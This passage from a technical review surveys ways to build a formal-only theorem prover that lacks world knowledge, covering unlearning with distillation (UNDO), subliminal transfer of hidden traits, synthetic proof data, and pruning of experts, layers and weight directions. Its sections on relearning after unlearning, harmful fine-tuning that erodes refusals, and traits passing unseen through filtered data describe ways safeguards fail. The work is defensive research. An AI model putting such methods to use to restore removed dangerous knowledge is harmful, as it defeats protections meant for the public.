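1. Apply an unlearning loss, such as entropy maximization, to the general model. On the language task this took 100 updates.
2. Create a network of the same design with random weights.
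3. Run the original pretraining data through both networks and train the new one to match the unlearned one, for as many updates as the original pretraining took.

Only the unlearning step needs labelled examples, which make up less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. Filtering needs a decision about every document.

The student also trains on the Korean text, but it learns little Korean because its targets are the teacher's predictions, not the actual next word. Entropy maximization had raised the teacher's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38. A uniform guess over the roughly 256,000 vocabulary tokens would score about 12.45, so the teacher's predictions were spread almost evenly. The teacher's loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

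The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and some relearned nearly as slowly as a network pretrained on filtered data. The improvement depended on the teacher. In arithmetic, distillation helped less after RMU than after entropy maximization. RMU had left the network with only 62% accuracy on the retain set, compared with 80% for entropy maximization.

The models from Sasaki and colleagues, which suppressed nearly everything except mathematics, could be good teachers for a prover. Fine-tuning easily restored what those models had lost, but it might not do so as easily in a student trained from random weights. The evidence for this comes from Korean and multiplication, which are much narrower than knowledge of people and the world.

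### Damaging the old network and repairing it

Pretraining a whole new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing the copy. They call this method UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). After the unlearning step, it makes the student from the unlearned model's own weights:

```
θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N
```

Here θ stands for all the weights, and N is random noise of the kind used to initialize new networks. α sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.30 give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.218. At α = 0 the student is an exact copy of the teacher, and when α and β are both 1 it is a new random network. α mattered much more than β, and shrinking the weights without adding noise (β = 0) also worked.

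The student then trains to match the unlearned model's outputs until it regains 95% of that model's performance on the retain set or completes one pass through the pretraining data. Those outputs can help the student relearn English, but they contain little that would help it relearn Korean.

A larger α made relearning slower, but the repair took more computation. In the language test, resistance to relearning rose roughly in step with computation. In arithmetic, α had to reach about 0.55 before UNDO made much difference. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a network retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. Since that reduction is modest, UNDO's main advantage over filtering is that it needs labels for only 0.01% of the data.

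The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues tried to remove its knowledge of the biology and computer security covered by the WMDP tests. UNDO made the forgetting harder to reverse, but the models scored 4.88% lower on average on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Other methods achieved a similar trade-off.

Lee and colleagues blame a lack of training. Gemma had read 2 trillion tokens, and they could repair it with only 300 million, or 0.015% as many. The model recovered only from light damage. The original scored 55% on MMLU. After repair it scored 49% at α = 0.25, 37% at α = 0.35 and 25% at α = 0.6, which is what guessing would give on a four-option test. In the language test, repairing a network damaged at α = 0.6 took about 35% of the pretraining data. The same share for Gemma would be 700 billion tokens, more than O'Brien's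 models read in their entire pretraining. Someone building a prover could accept lower MMLU scores, since much of what MMLU tests is knowledge they want to remove. But the proving skill would also need repair, and Lee and colleagues did not measure that skill.

The Gemma experiment also exposed a problem with forget sets. The WMDP forget and retain documents seem to differ in more than subject, and Lee and colleagues suspected that unlearning methods were reacting to those other differences, reaching a low training loss but failing on the test questions. So they had a general model turn both sets into questions and answers in the same format. A forget set of chat logs and a retain set of Lean files would differ far more, so a model could learn to stop answering whenever the input looks like a chat, without losing what it knows about people.

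### Distilling ignorance into a pretrained model

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, had more success with a pretrained student. Their teacher was one of O'Brien's filtered models, which had never learned the dangerous biology, and their student was Zephyr, a general model often used in unlearning experiments. They used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a continuation and the teacher supplies probabilities at every token, so the student gets corrections on text it would actually produce.

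They compared the distilled Zephyr with a Zephyr treated with RMU, then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The table gives accuracy in percent, with GSM8K scores measured before the fine-tuning.

| Model | Dangerous biology, before fine-tuning | Dangerous biology, after | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered teacher | 24.63 | 25.19 | 10.61 |
| Zephyr with RMU | 28.07 | 36.25 | 32.45 |
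| Zephyr distilled from the teacher | 31.32 | 31.97 | 17.89 |

The distilled model's biology score hardly changed, while the RMU model regained eight points. This is weak evidence against the oracle-matching result, because school mathematics has little to do with biology. Lee and colleagues attacked their models with the forgotten subject itself, an attack that Shang and colleagues did not run on Zephyr.

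They did run a harsher attack in their main experiments, which were about refusing harmful requests and used a teacher that had learned to be safe during pretraining. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the distilled student complied with 51% of harmful requests, compared with 57% for a model that had received only ordinary safety training. At 20% and above, the two were about equally unsafe, while the teacher complied with only 23% of harmful requests at 20%. This fits Lee's finding that a pretrained student still has the old abilities in its weights, even though distillation protects it against milder fine-tuning.

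The loss in mathematics would matter more to someone building a prover. The distilled Zephyr solved 18% of the school problems, compared with 32% for the RMU version. The teacher solved only 11%, so the student probably inherited some of the teacher's weakness at mathematics along with its lack of biology knowledge.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student may also pick up traits that nobody can see in its training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect and called it subliminal learning. They gave a teacher a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it generate unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. They removed anything connected with the trait, but a student fine-tuned on the rest often acquired it anyway. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), the unrelated data in these experiments can also be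 solutions to Python problems, which are closer to formal proofs than lists of numbers are.

The effect can be large. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on number lists from a teacher that preferred cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of answers, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for one trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. When the teacher answered medical questions instead of listing numbers, the figure fell to 34.3%. Proofs, like medical answers, are specialised text, so they might also carry traits less well than random numbers, but this experiment did not include them.

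The researchers used a small network that reads handwritten digits to explain why shared starting weights matter. It had one output for each of the ten digits and some extra "ghost" outputs that played no part in the task. The teacher trained on labelled digits. The student then learned to copy only the teacher's ghost outputs on random noise. When both networks started from the same random weights, the student recognised 75.16% of digits without having seen any in training. When they started from different weights, it recognised 9.52%, about the same as guessing.

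If the teacher and student each take a single training step from the same weights, the effect on the student's digit outputs is roughly:

```
change ≈ −η_student · η_teacher · (M · Mᵀ) · g
```

The two η values are step sizes, and g is the gradient of the teacher's loss, so −g points towards the correct answers. The matrix M measures how strongly a change in the ghost outputs on noise is linked to a change in the digit outputs on a real image. It appears twice because learning digits changes the teacher's ghost outputs, and copying those outputs then changes the student's digit outputs.

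If M were a single number, say −3, then M · Mᵀ would be 9, and the student would move in the same direction as the teacher. The product can never be negative. With different starting weights, the two numbers might be −3 and 2, and their product of −6 would push the student in the opposite direction. Over many outputs, such pushes mostly cancel. In real training, the alignment is weak and noisy but adds up over many steps.

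Newer results show that a different start reduces the risk without eliminating it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used 160-million-parameter Pythia models that differ in starting weights, training data order, or both. It also paired Pythia with OLMo, a model of a different design. The students trained on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal. The table shows how often a student came to favour that animal more than every control student did, and by how much in those cases.

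| What teacher and student had in common | Share of runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Not even the design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Some effects were large despite the low medians, including a gain of 61 points between models with neither in common. In Pythia, the strongest transfers between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

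The preference spread more easily through soft labels, where the teacher supplied full probabilities. It passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students from the same base model as the teacher had no consistent advantage. However, a student that had completed only 2,000 of its 143,000 pretraining steps acquired almost nothing, even from a fully pretrained teacher. By 4,000 steps, students could acquire the preference. Perhaps a network has to learn something about animals before it can prefer one. If so, a student that never reads ordinary text might never be able to acquire the preference, but Tang and colleagues tested only models pretrained on broad text.

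The effect is also inconsistent. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that two Llama 3 students barely changed when a prompt had given the teacher its trait, whereas Hadley and Gultepe saw preferences of nearly 100% in a Llama 3.1 model under a similar procedure. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, but Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained every weight.

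In most of these experiments the trait was a simple preference, such as a liking for owls, which is very different from a working knowledge of human psychology. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces such traits to a single direction in the teacher's activations. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote its data prevented nearly all the transfer. World knowledge is unlikely to fit in one direction, so it's probably harder to pass on by accident. A general teacher's dispositions, such as a habit of pleasing its users, seem more likely to transfer.

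### Choosing a student and its training text

Subliminal learning is another reason to start the student from random weights. A company that pretrains its own teacher should also use a different random seed for the student, because the teacher and student in the digit experiment started from the same random weights. UNDO may be vulnerable to it, since its student keeps a shrunken copy of the teacher's weights. Hadley and Gultepe found that adding noise to a model strengthened subliminal learning 1.9-fold in Gemma and 1.3-fold in Llama, but their teacher and student shared the noisy weights. UNDO adds noise only to the student, and the student resisted relearning better as α grew, so subliminal learning apparently did not bring back the hidden Korean.

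An easier way to build a prover is to fine-tune a pretrained model on proofs, as was done for Kimina-Prover. This keeps the benefit of pretraining on general text, which helped GPT-f prove more theorems. It also keeps the world knowledge learned from that text, because training on Lean proofs creates no pressure to change what the network has learned about people. Lee's reference network was trained directly to respond to Korean as if it had never learned the language, and it still recovered the ability quickly. A model that was only fine-tuned on proofs should recover its world knowledge at least as fast.

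A fresh student trained only on proofs has no world knowledge to recover, but it needs far more text. Lee's fresh students trained on the whole pretraining corpus, including its English text, so their success doesn't show that a student could become a strong prover from proofs alone. Still, GPT-f did respectably when trained on formal proofs alone, and a modern teacher could supply many more proofs than GPT-f had.

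The choice between bare proofs and reasoning traces, in which the teacher writes out its thinking before the proof, is harder. A trace for one step of the 2019 olympiad problem might include, "The examiners probably want us to try small values, so let's set a = 0." The student would learn a useful move from this, but also something about examiners. If a teacher wrote 10 million traces of 2,000 tokens each, the student would read 20 billion tokens of prose, more than all the mathematical text in GPT-f's pretraining. Even if only one token in a hundred concerned people or the world, the student would read 200 million such tokens.

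Prose is also more likely to carry hidden traits. Tang and colleagues note that two other teams had already used filtered natural-language text to pass preferences from one model family to another.

A plan doesn't have to be in English, however. When Liang and colleagues had Gemini plan the 2019 problem, it proposed its lemmas in Lean, and a trace could take the same form:

```
have h1 : ∀ b, f (f b) = 2 * f b + f 0 := sorry
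have h2 : ∀ a, f (2 * a) = 2 * f a - f 0 := sorry
have h3 : ∀ x y, f (x + y) = f x + f y - f 0 := sorry
```

In Lean, "sorry" is a placeholder for a missing proof. A student model could learn to plan before it proves by training on many outlines that use it. The outline doesn't show why anyone would think of setting a = 0, and that may be what the student learns best from the prose.

Even bare proofs can reflect the teacher's habits, because most theorems have many valid proofs and the kernel accepts them all. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's number lists with random numbers, matching only how often the teacher used each number at the start of its lists. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. The tactics and variable names a teacher uses most often could carry a signal in the same way. Renaming the variables by program and redoing the routine steps with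 Lean's automatic tactics should remove some of that signal.

Soft labels need a different precaution because the teacher's probabilities cover words that never appear in the proof. Tang and colleagues sharply reduced the transfer of a preference for bears by leaving 43 animal-name tokens out of the loss. A builder could similarly leave ordinary words out of the loss, or give a fresh student a vocabulary without them. Fragments of lemma names, such as "mul" and "pos", would have to stay unless the builder scrambled the names.

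### Generating formal text

A teacher model needs theorems to prove, and an untrained student needs many proofs to learn from. A program can supply both without a language model. In *Saturation-Driven Dataset Generation for LLM Mathematical Reasoning in the TPTP Ecosystem*, Quesnel and Sileo (2025) start from the axioms in TPTP, a large library of problems for automatic theorem provers, and run one such prover, E, without giving it a goal. E applies its inference rules to the axioms, then to the results, and so on, a process called saturation.

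One of E's rules replaces part of a formula with something equal to it. Take three axioms about groups, where e is the neutral element and x⁻¹ is the inverse of x:

```
e · x = x
x⁻¹ · x = e
(x · y) · z = x · (y · z)
```

The third axiom gives (x⁻¹ · x) · y = x⁻¹ · (x · y). The second lets the prover replace x⁻¹ · x with e, and the first then turns e · y into y. The result is a new theorem, x⁻¹ · (x · y) = y, which is useful for cancelling terms. E records which formulas it used to derive each new one, so every theorem comes with its proof.

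The number of consequences grows very quickly, so E stops at a time limit. Most of the theorems it finds are dull, so another program, AGInTRater, scores each one. It penalises long formulas and rewards those that combine concepts which rarely occur together in the axioms. It also measures a theorem's usefulness as the share of the formulas derived from it that are themselves interesting. If E derived 40 formulas from a theorem and 10 of them counted as interesting, the theorem's usefulness would be 0.25. Scoring makes the output less shallow than randomly combining rules would, although Quesnel and Sileo don't claim that the scores match a mathematician's taste.

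Quesnel and Sileo turned the best theorems into three kinds of exercise. A model has to decide whether some premises imply a theorem, pick the smallest sufficient set of premises from a list with distractors, or put the shuffled steps of a proof back in order. A different automatic prover, Vampire, checks the answers. On 3,000 such problems, three sizes of GPT-5 did worse as the proofs grew deeper, and the smaller ones failed almost completely at reordering proofs. The models ran at a low reasoning setting and without examples, so these results are weak evidence of their best performance. The results suggest, though, that the exercises are not trivial. Quesnel and Sileo offer the exercises as training data but report no model trained on them.

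A Lean prover would need these proofs in Lean. The builder could write a program to translate the theorems, then have the teacher or an automatic tactic prove them again, with the kernel checking the result. First-order saturation also leaves out induction. From the rules n + 0 = n and n + S(m) = S(n + m), where S(m) is the number after m, E can prove 0 + 5 = 5 and the same fact for any other particular number. It can't prove 0 + n = n for every n, because that takes induction. A student trained only on such proofs would learn a lot of algebra but no induction, so the builder would need another source of examples, such as Mathlib or a system like Minimo that generates its own problems.

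## Pruning experts, layers and weight directions

Pruning a finished general model avoids the long training run that a new student model needs. Most people who prune models only want to save memory, so they carefully test what the pruned model can still do but rarely check whether its other knowledge and abilities are gone. Their tests cover coding, mathematics in prose and logic puzzles, but not theorem proving.

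### Scoring experts on sample text

A mixture-of-experts model is the natural place to start pruning because its layers are already divided into separate networks, called experts. In each layer, a small router network scores the experts for every token and picks the best few, often 8 out of 128 or 256. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by a weight, called its gate, and sums the results. To prune the layer, the builder deletes the experts that contribute least on the calibration corpus.

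*REAP the Experts* (2025) introduced a scoring rule that many later studies use for comparison. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) writes it as one formula:

```
S(j) = average of g_j(x) · ‖E_j(x)‖   over the calibration tokens x that the router sends to expert j
```

Here g_j(x) is the gate, and ‖E_j(x)‖ is the length of the vector that expert j outputs. Suppose the router sends two tokens to an expert, with gates of 0.6 and 0.5 and output lengths of 10 and 8. The contributions are 6 and 4, so the expert's score is their mean, 5. After the builder deletes the lowest-scoring experts, the router chooses among those that remain.

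The score is an average, so it doesn't depend on how many tokens an expert receives. This protects an expert that activates rarely but strongly on proofs. It could also protect an expert that is mostly useful for conversation, if a few English comments in the calibration corpus activate it strongly.

The calibration corpus largely decides which abilities survive. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Mosaic Pruning* that models pruned on general text did very badly at mathematics and coding. They argue that general text favours experts that are moderately useful everywhere, while specialists seem unused. Someone building a prover would calibrate on proofs instead, but the same problem could arise within mathematics. If the corpus contained only algebra, an expert that mattered for combinatorics or for reading Lean's error messages would also seem unused.

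### A coding model with half its experts

In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026) tried to turn two openly available general models into coding specialists. One was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers with 256 experts each and about 36 billion parameters. The calibration corpus held 3.15 million tokens, 70% from coding and software-tool tasks and 30% from general conversation.

The table shows Qwen's results after Jha deleted experts by REAP score. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ contain 164 and 378 Python problems, and the scores are the share the model solved on its first attempt. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 12 means the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as in a choice among 12 equally likely tokens.

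| Experts kept | Parameters (billions) | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on general chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.0 | 0.890 | 0.772 | 5.38 | 5.20 |
| 75% | 27.0 | 0.890 | 0.759 | 5.42 | 5.80 |
| 50% | 19.0 | 0.896 | 0.728 | 5.49 | 12.00 |
| 37.5% | 15.0 | 0.860 | 0.733 | 5.89 | 30.99 |
| 25% | 10.9 | 0.787 | 0.659 | 5.45 | 30.92 |

With half its experts removed, the model solved one more HumanEval+ problem than before, which is noise. Its MBPP+ score fell by a statistically significant amount, but general chat performance fell much more, which is the pattern the builder of a formal-only reasoner wants.

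Jha then tested a rule that aimed at that pattern directly. It divided each expert's average contribution on coding text by its average contribution on general text, and kept the experts with the highest ratios. The rule ruined the model, though it is probably the first one most people would try if they wanted a model to be ignorant of a subject. If one expert contributes 5.0 on code and 4.8 on general text, and another contributes 0.10 and 0.02, their ratios are about 1 and 5. The rule therefore keeps the second expert and deletes the first, even though the first contributes fifty times as much on code. Experts like the first handle things that every text needs, such as syntax and formatting.

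Experts that serve both kinds of text make removal difficult, because deleting them destroys the skill and keeping them preserves their other knowledge. Nothing in an ordinary general model pushes knowledge of people into separate experts, but a builder can arrange pretraining so that unwanted knowledge collects in parts that are easy to delete.

### Rules that work on one model and fail on another

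The second model in Jha's study was Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which has 30 layers of 128 experts. The table gives HumanEval+ scores for several scoring rules. Routing mass adds up an expert's gates over the whole corpus, so experts that many tokens use score higher. "Collapsed" means the model could not complete the test.

| Rule | Qwen, half kept | Qwen, quarter kept | Gemma, half kept |
|---|---|---|---|
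| No pruning | 0.890 | 0.890 | 0.927 |
| REAP | 0.896 | 0.787 | 0.762 |
| Routing mass | 0.872 | Collapsed | 0.890 |
| Code-to-general ratio | 0.201 | Collapsed | 0.640 |
| Random choice | 0.311 | Collapsed | 0.091 |

REAP was the best rule for Qwen, but when it removed half of Gemma's experts, the score fell by 16.5 points, and with only a quarter left the model solved no problems. Routing mass showed the opposite pattern across the two models. Jha doesn't explain the difference, because the models differ in several ways, and advises testing the rules again on each model. Someone building a prover can do this with little effort because Lean checks the results.

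Perplexity would be a poor substitute for that test. A Qwen model that had lost a random half of its experts had better code perplexity than the intact model, at 4.82 against 5.38, yet solved only 31% of HumanEval+. In a perplexity test, the model sees the correct text up to each point and predicts only the next token, so one bad prediction doesn't affect the next. When generating text, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, and the randomly pruned model fell into repetition. Perplexity is also sensitive to formatting. The intact Gemma had a perplexity of 12.2 on plain code samples and 170.8 on the same samples with its usual chat markers, although it writes good code.

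The evidence that Jha's specialist lost its general abilities is also a perplexity figure, which Jha calls a coarse proxy, so the warning applies to claims of removal too.

### Recovering some of the skill

Jha tried to repair the Qwen model that had kept only a quarter of its experts by training it on 1,863 of the intact model's answers to the calibration prompts. Training changed the router and added small adjustments to the attention and shared components, but left the surviving experts unchanged. The trainable parameters amounted to 0.86% of the model's parameter count. Training took under three hours on one desktop machine and raised the HumanEval+ score from 0.787 to 0.841, recovering 52% of the loss from pruning. The MBPP+ score recovered only 23% of its loss.

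Others report different results. According to Jha, this kind of light repair was insufficient in work on machine translation, where all the weights had to be retrained. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) cites a result that a short run of full retraining recovered about a third of the gap. Jha also twice evaluated the unrepaired model by mistake, once because a later step pruned the repaired file again and once because rounding erased the small updates. Comparing the files byte by byte exposed the error.

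A prover has an advantage here because it can try again. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* tests restarting the reply with a new random seed when a pruned model gets stuck in a loop. Jha gave each model one chance to fix its failed programs after seeing a failing test. The model with a quarter of its experts gained 3.9 points more from this than the intact one. Lean provides error messages automatically, so a prover that makes more mistakes on its first attempt might still do well.

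A developer who only wants a smaller model can more easily use quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Jha found that it matched or beat pruning until the size limit required fewer than three bits per weight. Quantization is meant to keep everything the model knows, so it doesn't help with removing world knowledge.

### Choosing experts for mathematics

REAP scores each expert separately, so it may keep two that do almost the same thing and delete a weaker one that nothing else can replace. Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, choose the whole group together. Their method, OptEP, looks for the experts whose combined output comes closest to that of the full layer:

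```
choose z to minimize   average of ‖ y(x) − ŷ(x; z) ‖²   over the calibration tokens
with z_e = 1 for each expert kept, z_e = 0 for each expert deleted, and s experts kept in total
```

Here y(x) is the full layer's output for token x, and ŷ(x; z) is the output using only the experts that z keeps. The method can also use the plain distance instead of its square. There are roughly 10³⁰ ways to keep 32 experts out of 128, too many to try, so OptEP lets each z_e take any value between 0 and 1, adjusts all of them together by gradient descent, and then keeps the s experts with the largest values. One version also gives more weight to tokens that use rarely chosen experts. A second stage retrains the remaining experts to imitate the full layer.

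For mathematics, the calibration corpus consisted of the model's own solutions to a large set of problems, limited to those with correct answers. The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 competition problems solved by three models with 128 experts per layer. OptEP here includes the extra weighting and retraining.

| Model | Method | 32 kept | 48 kept | 64 kept | All 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
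| Qwen3-30B-A3B | REAP | 76.1 | 91.9 | 94.7 | 96.4 |
| | OptEP | 87.4 | 94.4 | 96.1 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | REAP | 84.1 | 93.6 | 96.1 | 97.6 |
| | OptEP | 94.7 | 96.1 | 96.5 | 97.6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | REAP | 75.9 | 93.7 | 96.6 | 97.9 |
| | OptEP | 86.9 | 94.9 | 97.0 | 97.9 |

Removing three quarters of its experts lowered the largest model's score by three points, whereas removing a similar share at random left all three models solving fewer than 2% of the problems. This is the best evidence that a model specialized for mathematics needs only some of a general model's experts.

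Pruning hurt coding more than mathematics. With 48 experts per layer, the smaller Qwen model solved 94.4% of the mathematics problems, close to its original score, but its coding score fell from 60.6% to 53.5%, and under REAP it fell to 38.4%. A prover needs both skills, so it might tolerate less pruning than the mathematics results suggest. MATH-500 also checks only final answers, which is a less strict test than Lean's.

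The main results cover only mathematics and coding, so they don't measure how much other knowledge the pruned models retained. Retraining probably doesn't erase much of that knowledge, since it penalises moving the surviving experts far from their original weights.

### A few experts that every task needs

Some experts matter regardless of the subject. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found three of these "super experts" among the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Disabling them cut the model's score on MATH-500 from 88.0% to 1.4%, and its AIME scores from 80% on the 2024 exam and 73% on the 2025 exam to zero. The model repeated itself until it ran out of space instead of reasoning. Disabling three random experts had almost no effect. DeepSeek-R1 has 10 super experts among 15,677, and disabling them cut its MATH-500 score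 from 97.6% to 4.0%.

Super experts affect attention, the mechanism by which each token draws information from earlier ones. Language models tend to direct much of their attention to the first token, even when it means little, and this helps keep the rest of the computation stable. Super experts respond to the first token with outputs far larger than any others, which draw attention to it. Removing super experts eliminated about 90% of the attention to that token.

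Su and colleagues found the same super experts whether they ran web pages, school mathematics or code through the model, and training after pretraining didn't change which experts these were. A builder can therefore find them once, with the tool Su and colleagues published, and protect them before scoring the other experts.

The pruning also damaged mathematical reasoning more than common sense, the opposite of what a formal-only reasoner needs. With reasoning mode off, the same Qwen model's score on GSM8K, a test of school math word problems, fell from 89.6% to 42.4%, while its score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, fell only from 79.3% to 72.5%. The comparison is not exact, because answering multiple-choice questions about common sense is easier than writing out a solution. Still, careless pruning can clearly damage a model's reasoning before its knowledge of the world.

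### Removing layers

A builder can also delete layers, even from models without experts. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Removing some layers made little difference, but removing others sharply lowered scores on school word problems and Python problems while hardly changing the ability to summarise news articles.

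The pruned models often made elementary mistakes. One correctly planned the solution to a word problem, then wrote that 32 × 6 = 364. Another wrote a sensible program but closed a square bracket with a round one. To test arithmetic without requiring long answers, the researchers asked 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing a layer near the middle of the Llama model substantially reduced its accuracy even on these questions.

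The team then removed a quarter of the layers and tried to repair the models by training all their weights on the intact model's solutions to GSM8K problems, which exercise the same skill the team was testing.

| Model | Original GSM8K score | After pruning | Best score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

Mistral, the third model, reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% originally. Results from a model called Minitron suggest that more training may not be enough. Its developers removed half the layers of a Llama model and then trained it by distillation on about 94 billion tokens, yet it still did far worse than the original at simple arithmetic. But Minitron differs from the other models in too many ways for a clean comparison, and its developers reported better results after further training on mathematics and code.

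After repair, the pruned Llama kept nearly 90% of its performance on tests where a model only picks the most likely of several fixed answers, which include physical common sense and general academic knowledge, but only 63% on tests that required it to write something. Layer pruning therefore spares much of what a formal-only reasoner should lose and damages what it needs. Repeated attempts might hide some of the harm, since *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* cites a study in which layer-pruned models often found a right answer in many samples but almost never in a single one. Even so, a Lean prover that handles brackets poorly would waste most of its attempts.

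### Cutting directions in the weights

A finer-grained method removes patterns within a layer's weights instead of whole experts or layers. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, developed at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. The researchers designed it to stop a model from reciting its training data, and found that it also separated some kinds of knowledge from some kinds of reasoning.

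Curvature is how sharply a model's loss rises as its weights move in a given direction. A single memorised passage has sharp curvature, because reciting it exactly depends on precise weights. But each passage depends on different directions, so those directions looked nearly flat when the researchers averaged over about 20 million tokens. Directions that many texts use kept a high curvature in the average, so the edit keeps them and discards the flat ones.

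For a weight matrix W, let a be the activations that enter it and g the gradients at its output. The method uses two averages over the sample text:

```
A = average of a·aᵀ,   with eigenvectors v_j and eigenvalues μ_j
G = average of g·gᵀ,   with eigenvectors u_i and eigenvalues λ_i

C_ij = u_iᵀ · W · v_j
curvature of pair (i, j) ≈ λ_i · μ_j

W_edited = Σ C_ij · u_i · v_jᵀ   over the pairs kept
```

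The eigenvectors are the basic directions of each average, and the eigenvalues measure how strongly the sample text uses them. Each pair of directions defines one component of W, and C_ij is the amount of that component. The method ranks the pairs by curvature and keeps the highest until they make up a chosen share of the total. Suppose the values of λ are 3 and 1 and those of μ are 2 and 1. The four products are 6, 3, 2 and 1, totaling 12. To reach 60% of that, or 7.2, the method keeps the pairs with products 6 and 3 and sets the other two components to zero.

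Merullo and colleagues applied the 60% setting to two weight matrices in each of three layers of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Scores are percentages.

| Test | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training text | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| The same questions with the relevant article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 |
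| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 |
| Evaluating Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 |
| Logical deduction, seven objects | 32.8 | 30.4 |
| Spotting formal fallacies | 54.0 | 52.0 |

The edited model kept 95% to 106% of its performance on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions that came with the source text, but only 74% to 86% on factual recall and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem about sheep, it reproduced the original model's reasoning verbatim until it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

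### Which side proving lies on

Proving theorems probably uses abilities on both sides of this line. A proof assistant displays the current goal and the available hypotheses, so much of the work resembles logical deduction from supplied facts, the ability that survived best. Arithmetic did badly, but a prover could often leave a sum like 20 + 80 + 160 to Lean tactics that calculate by program. It would still need some arithmetic to guess useful values when planning a proof.

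Recalling lemmas looks more like recalling trivia. The edit barely changed accuracy on common facts, such as the largest city in a country, but reduced accuracy on rare ones, such as the names of companies' chief executives, by 78%. Most Mathlib lemma names are rare in general text, so the edit might well remove them. A builder could put the relevant lemmas in the prompt. The trivia scores with and without an article suggest that using supplied facts depends less on the discarded directions than recalling facts does.

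The least encouraging result for a prover is on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of academic subjects. Mathematics fell the most of its 14 subjects, from 23.4% to 15.8%. Bad arithmetic may explain some of the drop, but the test doesn't show how much. The formal fallacies puzzle is the closest to checking a proof, but its result is not very informative because the original model scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

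A builder could also measure curvature on proofs instead of general text. Directions used often in proofs, including those for common lemmas, would then count as shared and be kept, while directions used only for novels and news articles would look flat and could be removed. Merullo and colleagues did not try this, and Jha's trouble with experts that serve all text suggests that many directions would serve both proofs and other text.

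With general text, the edit removes the wrong knowledge for someone worried about manipulation. The psychology score on MMLU-Pro rose from 42.7% to 43.7%. Scores fell only from 75.1% to 73.1% on common-sense questions and from 76.4% to 74.7% on a test of recognising sarcasm. A model's knowledge of people comes from patterns that recur throughout its training text, so it probably sits in the shared directions that the edit keeps. The edit would be more useful to a developer who wants a small reasoner that looks up its facts.

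### Whether the lost knowledge is gone

Unlike unlearning, pruning an expert leaves its weights out of the new model's file. Whether this also removes the knowledge depends on what the remaining weights hold.

A higher perplexity on general chat doesn't show that this knowledge is gone. Jha's intact Qwen model had a perplexity of 5.2, which means it gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 19%. This fell to about 8% with half the experts deleted and about 3% with only a quarter left. Lee and colleagues' unlearned model gave correct Korean tokens a probability of around four in a million, yet it recovered its Korean quickly. The comparison is rough because the texts and models differ, but the pruned Qwen was plainly still predicting general conversation.

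Jha's repair experiment also shows that some of the lost ability returns easily. The repair was meant to restore coding, but it also lowered perplexity on general chat from 30.9 to 9.4, which reversed two thirds of the damage when measured as loss (the logarithm of perplexity). With a quarter of the experts, the repaired model predicted general chat better than the unrepaired model did with half.

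About 30% of the prompts behind the repair data were general, so the model got some direct training on general material. It may also have relearned the style of a chat assistant rather than any facts, much as the filtered models quickly relearned the style of medical papers. Still, fewer than 2,000 exchanges can't have taught it most of what it regained, so that ability must have survived in the remaining weights. Judging by the sizes of Jha's pruned models, those weights include roughly 3 billion parameters outside the deletable experts.

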